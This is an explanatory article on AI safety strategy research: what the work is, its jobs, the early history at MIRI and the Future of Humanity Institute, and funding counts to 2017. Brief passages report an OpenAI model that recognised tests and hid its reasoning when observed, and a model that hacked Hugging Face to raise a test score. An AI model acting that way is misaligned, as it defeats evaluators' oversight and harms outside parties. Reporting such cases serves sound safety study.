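# Strategy research in AI safety: what the work is, who has done it, and what it has changed

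## What strategy work is and which jobs it includes

Strategy research in AI safety is the study of which high-level plans would best reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Those risks include the misuse of AI to build weapons, the loss of human control over systems more capable than their makers, and the concentration of power in whoever owns such systems. The work dates from the mid-2000s, when a few people began to ask what anyone could usefully do about advanced AI before it existed. The field has stayed small, and its strategists have worked in university institutes, charities, foundations, think tanks, government offices and AI companies, often under other job titles.

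Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, of the research group Convergence Analysis, defined strategy research in general as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". In AI safety, the goal of lowering the risk of catastrophe is already settled, and the debate is about how to achieve it. Strategy research is easy to confuse with several related kinds of work. Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI governance deals with the laws, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. Advocates try to persuade someone with power to adopt a measure. Organisational planning, which is what most people mean by "strategy", serves an organisation's own aims, such as revenue, hiring and products.

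Macrostrategy, the broadest kind of strategy research, is the study of which issues matter most for humanity's long-term future. Usage varies between organisations. In its April 2026 career review, *Macrostrategy research*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours regretted that the work had no single agreed name and noted that it overlapped heavily with what people used to call global priorities research.

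Macrostrategists look for crucial considerations, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for facts or arguments that would radically change which goals are worth pursuing. His *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* gives the example of an orienteer who takes ever more careful compass readings, then discovers that the needle bears no relation to north, so all the earlier care was wasted. Rozendal and colleagues count the realisation that AI might threaten human survival as a crucial consideration. Much of the work comes before any such discovery and consists of clarifying questions in an area whose concepts and methods nobody has yet defined. Carrick Flynn named this disentanglement research, according to the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*.

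### Should a leading company delay its next model?

One example shows how these kinds of work differ. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the files anyone would need to copy it.

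Technical researchers can measure how present models behave and judge what six weeks of work might fix. The Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. Sometimes tests cannot establish whether a model is safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra model recognised tests as tests about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning once told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

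A governance researcher asks who should have the power to order a delay and how outsiders could check that it had happened. Amodei proposed a law that would bar a much stronger model from helping to improve its successors for its first 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait. Even a voluntary delay is hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts.

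An advocate needs a request that enough people will sign. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording masterful because the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later. People who doubted that it was time to slow down could still sign.

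Anthropic's planners had to work out what the delay would cost the company. According to Tech Trenches, the company's filing for a stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among its risk factors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

The strategist asks whether the delay would make a catastrophe less likely, and whether some other action would do more. Within a day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, had used the group's model to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since research would continue in the meantime, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic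 had also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimated that this would have a larger effect if the company kept it up through the period of fastest progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei had called the same six weeks "very substantial". The two judgements are compatible because Amodei was measuring against a commercial race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Lifland was measuring against the date when AI becomes dangerous. A planner cares about the company's position in the race, while a strategist cares about the danger from AI, and a company can give up a large share of its lead while hardly changing the risk to everyone else.

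Strategists also have to ask what China would do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slower America would give them less to learn from, so the newsletter concluded that the US could regulate alone and probably keep its lead. Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. The disagreement is mostly about how much time safety requires. The American lead might be enough if safety takes a year, but Lifland believes it will take many years, which is far longer than any estimate of the lead.

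### The jobs

Around 2022 the team behind AI Safety Fundamentals, a set of courses from the training organisation BlueDot, sorted strategy research into eight kinds, ordered roughly from most empirical to most conceptual. The first is monitoring, which means finding out what is going on now, for example in the supply chain for computer chips. The second is the study of historical parallels, such as the control of nuclear weapons, and the third is the study of feasibility, such as whether AI companies could regulate themselves without breaking antitrust law. The other five, in order, are technical forecasting, work on scenarios just before major advances in AI, developing strategy, assessing risks, and macrostrategy. The team treated developing strategy, which means working out what plan a given actor should have, as the purpose of all the other kinds.

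The 80,000 Hours review describes a narrower set of tasks, with an emphasis on new and speculative questions. Together, the two lists cover seven jobs that people have held.

| Job | Question | One output |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | When will AI reach a given level of ability, and how fast will it advance from there? | The AI Futures Project's timelines update of November 2026 |
| Assessing risks | How likely is each kind of catastrophe? | *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord |
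| Building scenarios | How might the critical years unfold? | *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project |
| Finding neglected issues | What large problem is almost nobody working on? | *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, on the moral status of AI systems |
| Comparing priorities | Which known problem deserves the next hour or the next grant? | Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* |
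| Drafting high-level plans | What should a particular government or company do? | *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China |
| Advising funders or executives | What follows for this budget or this decision? | Open Philanthropy's research on AI timelines, which informed its own grants |

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, often transformative AI, which means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. These estimates matter to strategy because a plan that takes fifteen years, such as training a generation of experts, is of little use if transformative AI is two years away. Forecasters with the same evidence still reach different estimates. *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's review of the AI Futures Project's November update, puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research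 in 2027 at somewhat under half, lower than the project's own estimate.

Drafting a plan is the kind of strategy work closest to advocacy, because it is hard to publish a plan for what two governments should do without seeming to campaign for it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* calls for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 by slowing research, requiring companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told the news site Semafor, in *View*, that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would make it compelling. Semafor's writer nonetheless described the group as advocating a temporary pause, and found the plan's picture of world leaders setting politics aside a bit like a fairy tale.

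It is uncertain how well anyone can do these jobs. AI Safety Fundamentals listed a few successes since 2015. They included work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, that "arguably" established computer chips as a point of control over AI, and research by Open Philanthropy that "arguably" showed that transformative AI could plausibly arrive this century. AI Safety Fundamentals also reported one expert's warning that strategy research is very hard to make "likely correct, convincing to others, and thorough enough to be action-guiding". One reason, according to the 80,000 Hours review, is that strategists theorise about systems and political conditions that do not exist yet, so they can seldom check a conclusion against reality.

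### A field, a post and a quarrel with governance

"Strategy" can mean a research field or a job within an organisation. Jasjeet Sekhon, who signed the July 2026 letter, is chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, according to The AI Daily Brief. Outsiders can learn little from such a title about whether its holder studies the risks of AI, the company's market position, or both. Employers also often advertise strategy research as "AI governance", even when the work has nothing to do with governments.

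Some people doubt that strategy work should be called research. One critic, in an online exchange with David Kristoffersson of Convergence Analysis, expected the work of reducing strategic uncertainty to look more like executives debating in a meeting than like Newton devising a theory of mechanics. Kristoffersson answered that the idea of reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects) had itself come out of something worth calling research. Each description fits some of the jobs in the table, since comparing problems can take years of philosophy and advising a chief executive on what to do in January may take an afternoon.

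Headcounts therefore depend on which jobs are included. Around 2022, one expert told AI Safety Fundamentals that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on big-picture AI strategy at organisations of more than one person. A guess from the same year put the number of people working on AI governance with a focus on the very long term at about 60. Neither figure includes planners with "strategy" in their job titles. Many contributors also work on strategy only part-time. Researchers at Redwood Research, for instance, work mainly on controlling and aligning AI systems but have published on broader plans. Counts often use full-time equivalents (FTE) for this reason, so someone who spends one day in five on strategy adds 0.2.

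People disagree about whether strategy is separate from governance. In a forum post, an organiser who wanted to build up the AI safety community divided it into four overlapping work groups: strategy, governance, technical work and movement building. Under this division, a strategist might recommend a review of the semiconductor supply chain, while a governance researcher might recommend that a particular company stop exporting chips to a particular country. The organiser compared strategy to the executive branch of a government and governance to its foreign ministry.

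One reader objected that people in governance already thought about both the whole strategy and its details. The reader asked what separating the two would achieve, and whether governance experts would then hear from strategists only through published reports, and preferred a division into governance, alignment and field-building. The organiser replied that the post described how people worked and did not recommend keeping them apart. The organiser added that some strategy work, such as forecasting AI progress from estimates of the brain's computing power, fit none of the reader's three groups. Another commenter asked whether governance organisations should defer to strategists, as the comparison with an executive branch implied, and the organiser thought that was too strong.

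On a third view, strategy is the first stage in a sequence. Strategists identify high-level goals, policy researchers turn them into detailed proposals, advocates win over decision-makers, and officials carry the proposals out. AI Safety Fundamentals adopted this view but added that later stages also inform earlier ones, as when an official's account of what is politically possible changes which goals look sensible.

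Forecasting, the organiser's example, is a good one because an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive matters as much to technical research and grantmaking as to law. The distinction therefore works for classifying questions, but much less well for classifying people, who move between the two kinds of question within a single paper, and hardly at all for classifying job titles.

### How to tell whether strategists changed anything

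Strategists seldom make the decisions they write about, so any claim that they influenced one needs evidence. There are three grades of evidence. The strongest is acknowledged influence, where the decision-maker has said that the strategist's work affected the decision. The next is documented contact, where records show that the strategist advised the decision-maker, but not that the advice changed the decision. The weakest is inferred influence, where the decision came after the work and resembles it, but there is no other evidence of a link.

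After Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the office of the UN Secretary-General invited him to advise on existential risk, and he contributed to a major UN report, so his contact with the UN is documented. The report called for AI regulation and for new international institutions to govern existential risks, proposals that 80,000 Hours described as in keeping with many of Ord's ideas. Ord's influence on these proposals can only be inferred from the similarity, since other advisers may have wanted the same things.

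There is less evidence that strategy research influenced Anthropic's waiting period. Lifland observed that the AI Futures Project had already written about the same technique under the name "deployment lags", but influence can only be inferred from the similarity and the earlier date. Readership is also weak evidence of influence. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios, which shows that the scenario reached someone with power but not what he did with it.

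People tailor their accounts to an audience, even when acknowledging someone's influence. In its stock market filing, Anthropic attributed its delay to the need to protect the model's weights from theft, according to Tech Trenches. In an essay a month later, Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. Executives may credit a respected researcher to make a decision look principled, or leave out one whose name would annoy investors.

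It is harder to know what the decision-maker would have done if the strategist had never written. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own training. Strategists had been recommending pauses for years, and someone who knew only the dates might credit them with this one, even though Altman attributed it to the breach. Their arguments may still have made a pause seem like an option before the breach made it urgent, but no public record can settle that.

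Influence is even harder to trace when it passes through many people. The 80,000 Hours review suggests that macrostrategists often influence grantmakers and nonprofit founders, whose priorities affect governments and companies only later. By then several people may have had the same idea, and the official who acts on it may never have heard of the person who published it first.

Influence can also do harm. The review's example is Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted imminent famine. President Nixon later signed a population commission into law, many Indian states made access to water, ration cards or medical care depend on sterilisation, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours presents these as governments acting on a vivid and badly mistaken forecast. But the evidence it gives is that the policies came after the book, so the influence is again inferred,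 and India had been running a national family-planning programme since 1952.

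## Strategy research at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2014

The first people paid to think about AI strategy worked at two small institutes, one in Oxford and one in California, that also did a good deal of other work. Nick Bostrom founded the Oxford institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), in 2005 as a three-year project. It lasted until 2024, and Ough calls it one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

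The Future of Humanity Institute began with very little money. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. Its first funder, the technology author James Martin, gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year, so the staff also applied for academic grants and did less relevant work to cover costs. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities.

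AI gradually became FHI's main focus. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew too long. By January 2011 he had an early manuscript on superintelligence to circulate at FHI's first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, over the next two years, and a study group there discussed Bostrom's drafts.

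The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, was known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000. Its staff did research, ran an annual conference and taught courses in rational thinking. They wrote strategy papers from at least 2009 onward, several of them with colleagues at FHI.

Carl Shulman came closest to being a full-time strategist. He had studied philosophy at Harvard, attended law school, and worked at a law firm and a hedge fund, according to EA Forum's *Carl Shulman*. MIRI paid his salary for years, mostly for strategic research. That research included *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper with Armstrong and Bostrom. FHI issued it as a technical report, which MIRI announced in *New Paper* (2013). In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on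 safety. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

### MIRI turns to mathematics

In early 2013 MIRI's leaders spent dozens of hours on planning, consulted more than 20 outside advisers, and moved the institute's main effort to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", their name for an AI that keeps humane values while it improves itself. They still thought that more strategic research would be highly valuable if it was good. MIRI (2013) published the plan in April and gave three reasons for spending only a minority of the research budget on strategy. First, few people had the knowledge and ability to contribute, and newcomers could hardly catch up because insiders had not clearly written up most of the analysis. Second, MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI because of Yudkowsky. Third, mathematicians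 could work on a crisp problem without first accepting MIRI's assumptions about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its being posted on the institute's blog.

These reasons concern who could do the work and who would listen, and they would hold even if strategy mattered more than mathematics. Shulman was still due to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy. Yudkowsky spent most of January to March on it, studying how fast a self-improving AI might advance.

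In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and Eliezer Yudkowsky defended MIRI's plan to three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser says he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build Friendly AI, such as how easily an attempt might go slightly wrong and produce something worse than an AI indifferent to people. He also hoped that mathematics would attract the most capable thinkers and that he could then interest some of them in strategy. He was already recruiting workshop participants to read a draft of Bostrom's book.

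Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. He and Amodei also questioned MIRI's belief that builders had to design an AI for safety from the ground up. Amodei was not convinced that an AI would be dangerous just because it used learned perception that nobody could inspect. MIRI's belief was a strategic judgement about what kind of AI would arrive and how early anyone had to intervene, and its turn to mathematics depended on it. MIRI was basing most of its research spending on this judgement, even though it had just decided to study such questions less.

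The focus on mathematics brought in new people. MIRI's *2013 in Review* counted 227 serious applications to its workshops in the second half of the year. Staff had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended. About half of the 23 were researchers who had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. In its plans for 2014, MIRI called the new focus "tested and validated" and planned to expand it. The recruitment results could show that mathematicians were easier to recruit than strategists, but not which group would do more to reduce the risk.

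### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, thought MIRI had its priorities in the wrong order. Dai and Muehlhauser argued about this around the start of September 2013, in the comments on *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, an earlier post by Dai on the forum LessWrong. In the post, Dai had worried that even a team set up to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible could do harm. Its members might grow too attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers to give up, or might leave with dangerous knowledge and start their own AI projects.

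Dai extended the worry to MIRI's workshops. People who came to work on a Friendly AI problem might move on to problems in general AI and so bring dangerous AI closer. Dai saw no apparent downside to drawing people into strategy research, thought it obviously had too few people, and asked why MIRI was making almost no effort to recruit them.

Muehlhauser disagreed that there were "almost no efforts" on strategy, since MIRI was paying Shulman and most of its publications were about strategy. But he thought new strategic insight now took a great deal of work, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had "picked up most of the low-hanging fruit" over the previous 15 years. Bostrom's book had taken many person-years, and Muehlhauser was not sure it contained any strategic insight new to insiders. He thought technical work might at least yield some strategic knowledge along the way, such as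 how hard Friendly AI was and whether a company like Google could help with it. When Dai asked how much it had yielded so far, Muehlhauser answered that it had yielded very little, since the work had only just begun.

Dai found it fairly easy to write about strategy and said readers liked the results. Muehlhauser had the impression that the insiders had already considered most of Dai's ideas. He added that people at MIRI's strategy meetings very quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. Dai called this crazy. Other people could not check reasoning that only two or three people knew, and they would have to work it out again themselves.

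Muehlhauser agreed, and said he had tried to fix it. He said more pay would not make Yudkowsky or Shulman write faster, and paying other people to talk to them and write up notes had mostly failed unless he did the writing himself. In an earlier discussion with Dai, he had said that calling for strategists brought in many volunteers who had read fewer than 100 pages on the subject. He thought a person had to read 500 pages and then talk regularly with MIRI or FHI for months before anyone could tell whether they would be useful.

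Muehlhauser was estimating what it would take to produce ideas that would be new to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Shulman, and those were scarce. Dai instead wanted a public literature that many people could read, criticise and extend, and newcomers could add to it once they had caught up with what was already public. I think Dai's case holds up well even if Muehlhauser's estimate was right, because nobody outside MIRI could use or correct an argument that had never been written down.

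As a low-effort remedy, Muehlhauser offered to lower his standards and post "quick and dirty" thoughts on a single strategic question to LessWrong, to see whether they would start a debate. The conclusion in the thread was that the experiment seemed to have failed, though one participant had found the post useful.

### What a year of strategy research cost

In early 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed MIRI's 2013 research and divided it into three kinds. Strategic research aimed to clarify how the future was likely to unfold and what people could do now to improve it. Expository research explained existing work that lacked a clear write-up. Friendly AI research dealt with the technical problems. He counted strategic and expository work together because most of the writings were a mix of the two.

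The count came to four papers that MIRI published itself, four papers aimed at journals, four chapters in an academic book, nine in-depth blog posts, 14 short posts and 16 interviews with experts. This slightly overstates the year's work, since the book chapters date from 2011 and 2012, but it also leaves out unpublished work, including more than 100 hours spent commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book.

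An interview took a few hours of staff time, a short post 5 to 25 hours, and an in-depth post 10 to 60. At those rates, the 23 posts took between 160 and 890 hours in total, or about four weeks to five months of one person's full-time work.

Muehlhauser had no measurements of what the work had achieved, only impressions and a few conversations with people who followed it. Attempts to test MIRI's assumptions had weakly confirmed some of them. Research on new questions had typically shifted the staff's views only slightly. The interviews had produced useful contacts, but he could not tell whether the writing had helped other researchers. His best evidence of outside use was that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours had linked to a post on combining models when they explained their research strategies. The links do not show that the post changed a grant or a piece of careers advice.

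Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI should stop conducting large strategic projects and instead explain what insiders already knew and describe open questions for others to study. Writing up an old result took less effort than producing and writing up a new one, and MIRI and FHI had a large backlog. Graduate students were also asking which papers they could write. Nick Beckstead's philosophy dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future, which had come partly out of conversations with FHI, was a precedent. For 2014 Muehlhauser planned at least four interviews a month, short descriptions of research projects for students, and a reading guide to Bostrom's book. This was much closer to what Dai had asked for than the April 2013 plan, in which MIRI had doubted that more exposition was worth much.

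### Ten theses for one update

Muehlhauser also wrote in the review that strategists must be prepared to accept that "10 PhD theses worth of work" might yield only a single 2:1 Bayesian update on a question that matters to strategy, such as when advanced AI will arrive or how fast it will then improve.

A Bayesian update is a change in the probability of a belief in response to evidence. It is easiest to calculate with odds, the chance that the belief is true against the chance that it is false:

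new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true with how probable it would be if the belief were false. In a 2:1 update, the evidence is twice as probable if the belief is true, so the odds double. Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1:1, which become 2:1, or 67%. Someone who starts at 20% has odds of 1:4, which become 2:4, or 33%.

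Ten theses at about four years each take about 40 years of work, so an institute with two strategists would need about 20 years for one such update. This partly explains why MIRI left large projects to others. Getting close to certainty would take far more work, since raising a belief from 20% to 89% would require five independent updates in the same direction, or fifty theses.

A small update can still be worth the work if it crosses the point at which someone would act differently. Suppose a foundation would drop its slow projects once it put the chance of advanced AI within 15 years above 25%. Raising its estimate from 20% to 33% would change its whole budget. If its threshold were 50%, the same forty years of work would not change its decisions. Muehlhauser's figure was a guess, and instead of giving up, he wanted more researchers to share the work because the stakes were so high.

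### Bostrom's case for strategic analysis

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in the summer of 2014, was more hopeful about what strategy research could still find. In the last chapter, "Crunch time", which a weekly online reading group covered in *Superintelligence 29*, he argued that if superintelligence is coming, people should work on problems that need to be solved before it arrives. The work should also be very unlikely to do harm, and extra effort should bring a lot of extra progress. He thought the two aims that best met these tests were strategic analysis, by which he meant the search for crucial considerations, and building up a capable community of researchers and funders.

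His main argument was that people did not know which direction was better on many of the central questions. In most fields, someone who wants to help knows roughly what would be an improvement and is unsure only how to achieve it or how much it would matter. With AI, it was unclear even whether faster or slower progress was better, a question that *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (Haggstrom 2014) also called complicated. Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A "state risk", such as that of nuclear war, lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, so taking longer to reach a safer condition increases exposure. A "step risk" comes from a transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and delay reduces it only if people use the time to prepare. Whether to slow down therefore depends on which kind of risk is larger and on how well people would use the extra years.

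Research on brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, raised the same difficulty. Someone might promote it hoping that the first powerful digital minds would be humanlike. But partial success could give AI developers brain-inspired methods before anyone had a working emulation, and Bostrom thought AI built that way might be especially hard to make safe. Even if emulation came first, the world would still have to go through a second transition, to artificial superintelligence. A donor who had missed either point could spend a fortune making things worse. Bostrom thought other such points might still be easy to find, because so few people had looked.

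Muehlhauser had told Dai almost the opposite a year earlier. Neither had a way to measure what was left to discover. If one more consideration can always reverse the conclusion, as Bostrom argued, it is hard to say when to stop searching and act. Still, the book clearly answered Dai's complaint, because it let anyone read and criticize much of what had circulated only among insiders.

### What people credit to the book

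*Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller. Sandberg writes that it helped start a global conversation about the future of AI, and that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. In 2015 FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the first grants of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the same risks. The book's effect on funding is inferred, and the account comes from inside FHI, which benefited. The effect is still plausible, because a famous book makes it easier for a small research group to raise money.

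Elon Musk recommended the book publicly in August 2014 and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million the following January, and people often credit the book with drawing him in as well. But in June 2014, before it was published, Musk had told CNBC that he was investing in AI companies to keep an eye on a technology he thought dangerous. The book therefore did not create his concern, though it may have sharpened it or pointed him to people worth funding.

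The case that the book influenced OpenAI's founding is similar. Sam Altman recommended the book on his blog in February 2015, and he and Musk were among the company's founders that December. Altman's recommendation is good evidence that he took the argument seriously, but it doesn't show that he helped start the company because of it. If the book did contribute, it helped create a company that became a leading competitor in the kind of race between AI developers that Bostrom had warned about at length.

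FHI researchers had contact with governments, but these examples don't show that it changed any policy. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and he and several colleagues gave evidence to the British parliament over the years. FHI had some access even without the book. Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote a chapter on existential risk for the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

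The strategists also took their ideas to new jobs. By August 2016 Muehlhauser was a research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. Its *A conversation with Carl Shulman*, from that month, records him consulting Shulman, by then a research associate at FHI, about which kinds of beings deserve moral concern and so might be a target for the funder's grants.

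## The first funded centres and the change of name to AI governance, 2015 to 2018

Until 2015, strategy researchers depended on what FHI and MIRI could spare from their general funds. In July of that year the Future of Life Institute awarded $1.5 million, the largest grant in its AI safety research programme, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for strategy research. This was the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), with Nick Bostrom as director. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy provided the money. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the programme planned to give about $7 million to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants, most of them in computer science.

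Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, reports that Bostrom proposed that the centre develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact, and test them before anyone built superhuman AI. Policies for nuclear fission and other powerful technologies had often come after the technology was in use. Bostrom wanted to start early because safety strategies for AI might take decades to put in place.

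The centre hired two people in 2016, and the Future of Humanity Institute announced them together. Miles Brundage, a doctoral candidate at Arizona State University, became its policy fellow. He worked on computer models of AI policies and planned a workshop where people from companies and elsewhere would test policies against different futures. Jan Leike, who had just finished a dissertation on machine learning, did technical alignment research, including a project with OpenAI and DeepMind on what a learning system should do when its reward signal becomes sparse or disappears. By the end of the year he had moved to DeepMind. So only one of the two posts at the first strategy centre was a strategy post. This fits the university's description of the money as being for "policy and technical research" in Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial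 intelligence* (2015).

The centre's publications were similarly mixed. By September 2016 it listed three papers. Bostrom's was about how openness in AI development would affect races between developers. Toby Ord's compared the development of the atomic bomb with that of AI, covering secrecy, competition between countries and the role scientists might play in controlling what they had made. The third, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, was a technical paper on how people could repeatedly switch off a learning system without it learning from the interruptions, and it got by far the most press. Several more papers were in draft. In one, Ord suggested that if all developers acted rationally, they might have strong reasons to avoid the reckless race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled.

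None of this was yet a policy that a government could enact. In August 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher in the group that grew out of SAIRC, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) that the group still lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". She attributed this to the uncertainty of the problem and said much of the work still consisted of framing the questions. The proposal had probably promised more than could be done in three years with $1.5 million.

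FHI's best evidence of influence in these years came from outside SAIRC. In April and May 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, gave written and oral evidence to the British parliament's science committee. In October the committee recommended a standing commission on AI, citing, by FHI's account, a submission by FHI and its partners. That counts as acknowledged influence on the committee. In January 2017 the government announced that it intended to create the commission, but FHI's influence on that decision can only be inferred. FHI also reported that funders had adopted some of the ideas it presented to a large foundation, several major donors and a government agency. It named neither the ideas nor the funders, so outsiders can't check the claim.

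### Smaller projects and a much larger one

The same grant programme paid for several smaller strategy projects. One was Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which tried to answer, for a broad audience, when AI would be able to do almost anything a human can, what would happen then, and how to make it go well. It estimated the computing performance of the brain, as a clue to when hardware would be able to match it, and collected cases of abrupt progress in other technologies, to judge how likely a sudden jump in AI was. AI Impacts spent only about $20,000 of the grant money in 2016, yet other strategists used its work. The timelines in Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, the most important strategy document of the period, came from a survey of AI researchers that Grace ran with colleagues at FHI.

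Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, borrowed his methods from engineering. He proposed to analyse the building of superintelligence with fault trees, diagrams that break a disaster down into the events that would have to happen first. He would estimate the probability of each event, then calculate how much an action such as a government requirement for safety measures would reduce the danger.

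Cotton-Barratt's project was the most purely strategic in the programme, because it was about which AI safety work people should fund first. The summary in Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* says his model would weigh problems that might arise soon against problems that might arise in decades. If human-level AI arrives early, only people working now can deal with it, whereas more people can join the work if it arrives late. On the other hand, people are better at solving problems close at hand, and someone has to build up capacity for the longer-term ones. The project spent about $40,000 in 2016.

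In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charitable foundation, gave the University of Cambridge £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, roughly ten times SAIRC's grant. The proposal came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge partner in SAIRC, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The money would last ten years and pay for about ten postdoctoral posts, so young academics could hope for a career in the subject. But the new centre's philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists would study the short-term as well as the long-term effects of AI, and only part of that work was strategy.

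### Farquhar's count

In February 2017 Sebastian Farquhar added up what the whole field was spending, in a post for the Centre for Effective Altruism reprinted as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. The total went from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Adding up the projects he classed as strategy gives its share:

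| Year | All AI safety | Strategy | Strategy's share | Share without AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | $0.80m | 46% | 46% |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $0.93m | 28% | 36% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $1.50m | 23% | 30% |

Strategy spending nearly doubled in two years, while its share of the field's spending halved. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his own entries imply a rise of 61%, or 29% for FHI and SAIRC alone. On any of these figures, strategy grew more slowly than the field, which doubled that year. The largest part of the field's growth came from technical projects, mostly at universities, funded by the Future of Life Institute.

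The last column of the table leaves out the companies because of a caveat Farquhar raised himself. He assumed that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, and warned that someone who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could appear about ten times as expensive without doing ten times the work. Strategy still declines when the companies are left out, but by less.

He also left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science, sorted many projects by their abstracts alone, and guessed when grantees would spend their money. His strategy category is broad and includes nearly all of FHI, including some technical work, as well as a Michigan study of trading algorithms and financial crises. He counted the Leverhulme centre under ethics, at $50,000 for 2016. The true share for strategy alone was probably below 23%.

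Farquhar thought strategy had fallen behind because the training route for non-technical work was harder to specify and improve. A student who wanted to work on technical safety could take a doctorate in machine learning, but no degree led to a job in AI strategy. He suggested creating a master's or doctoral course, and worried that policymakers would otherwise lack guidance on long-run strategy.

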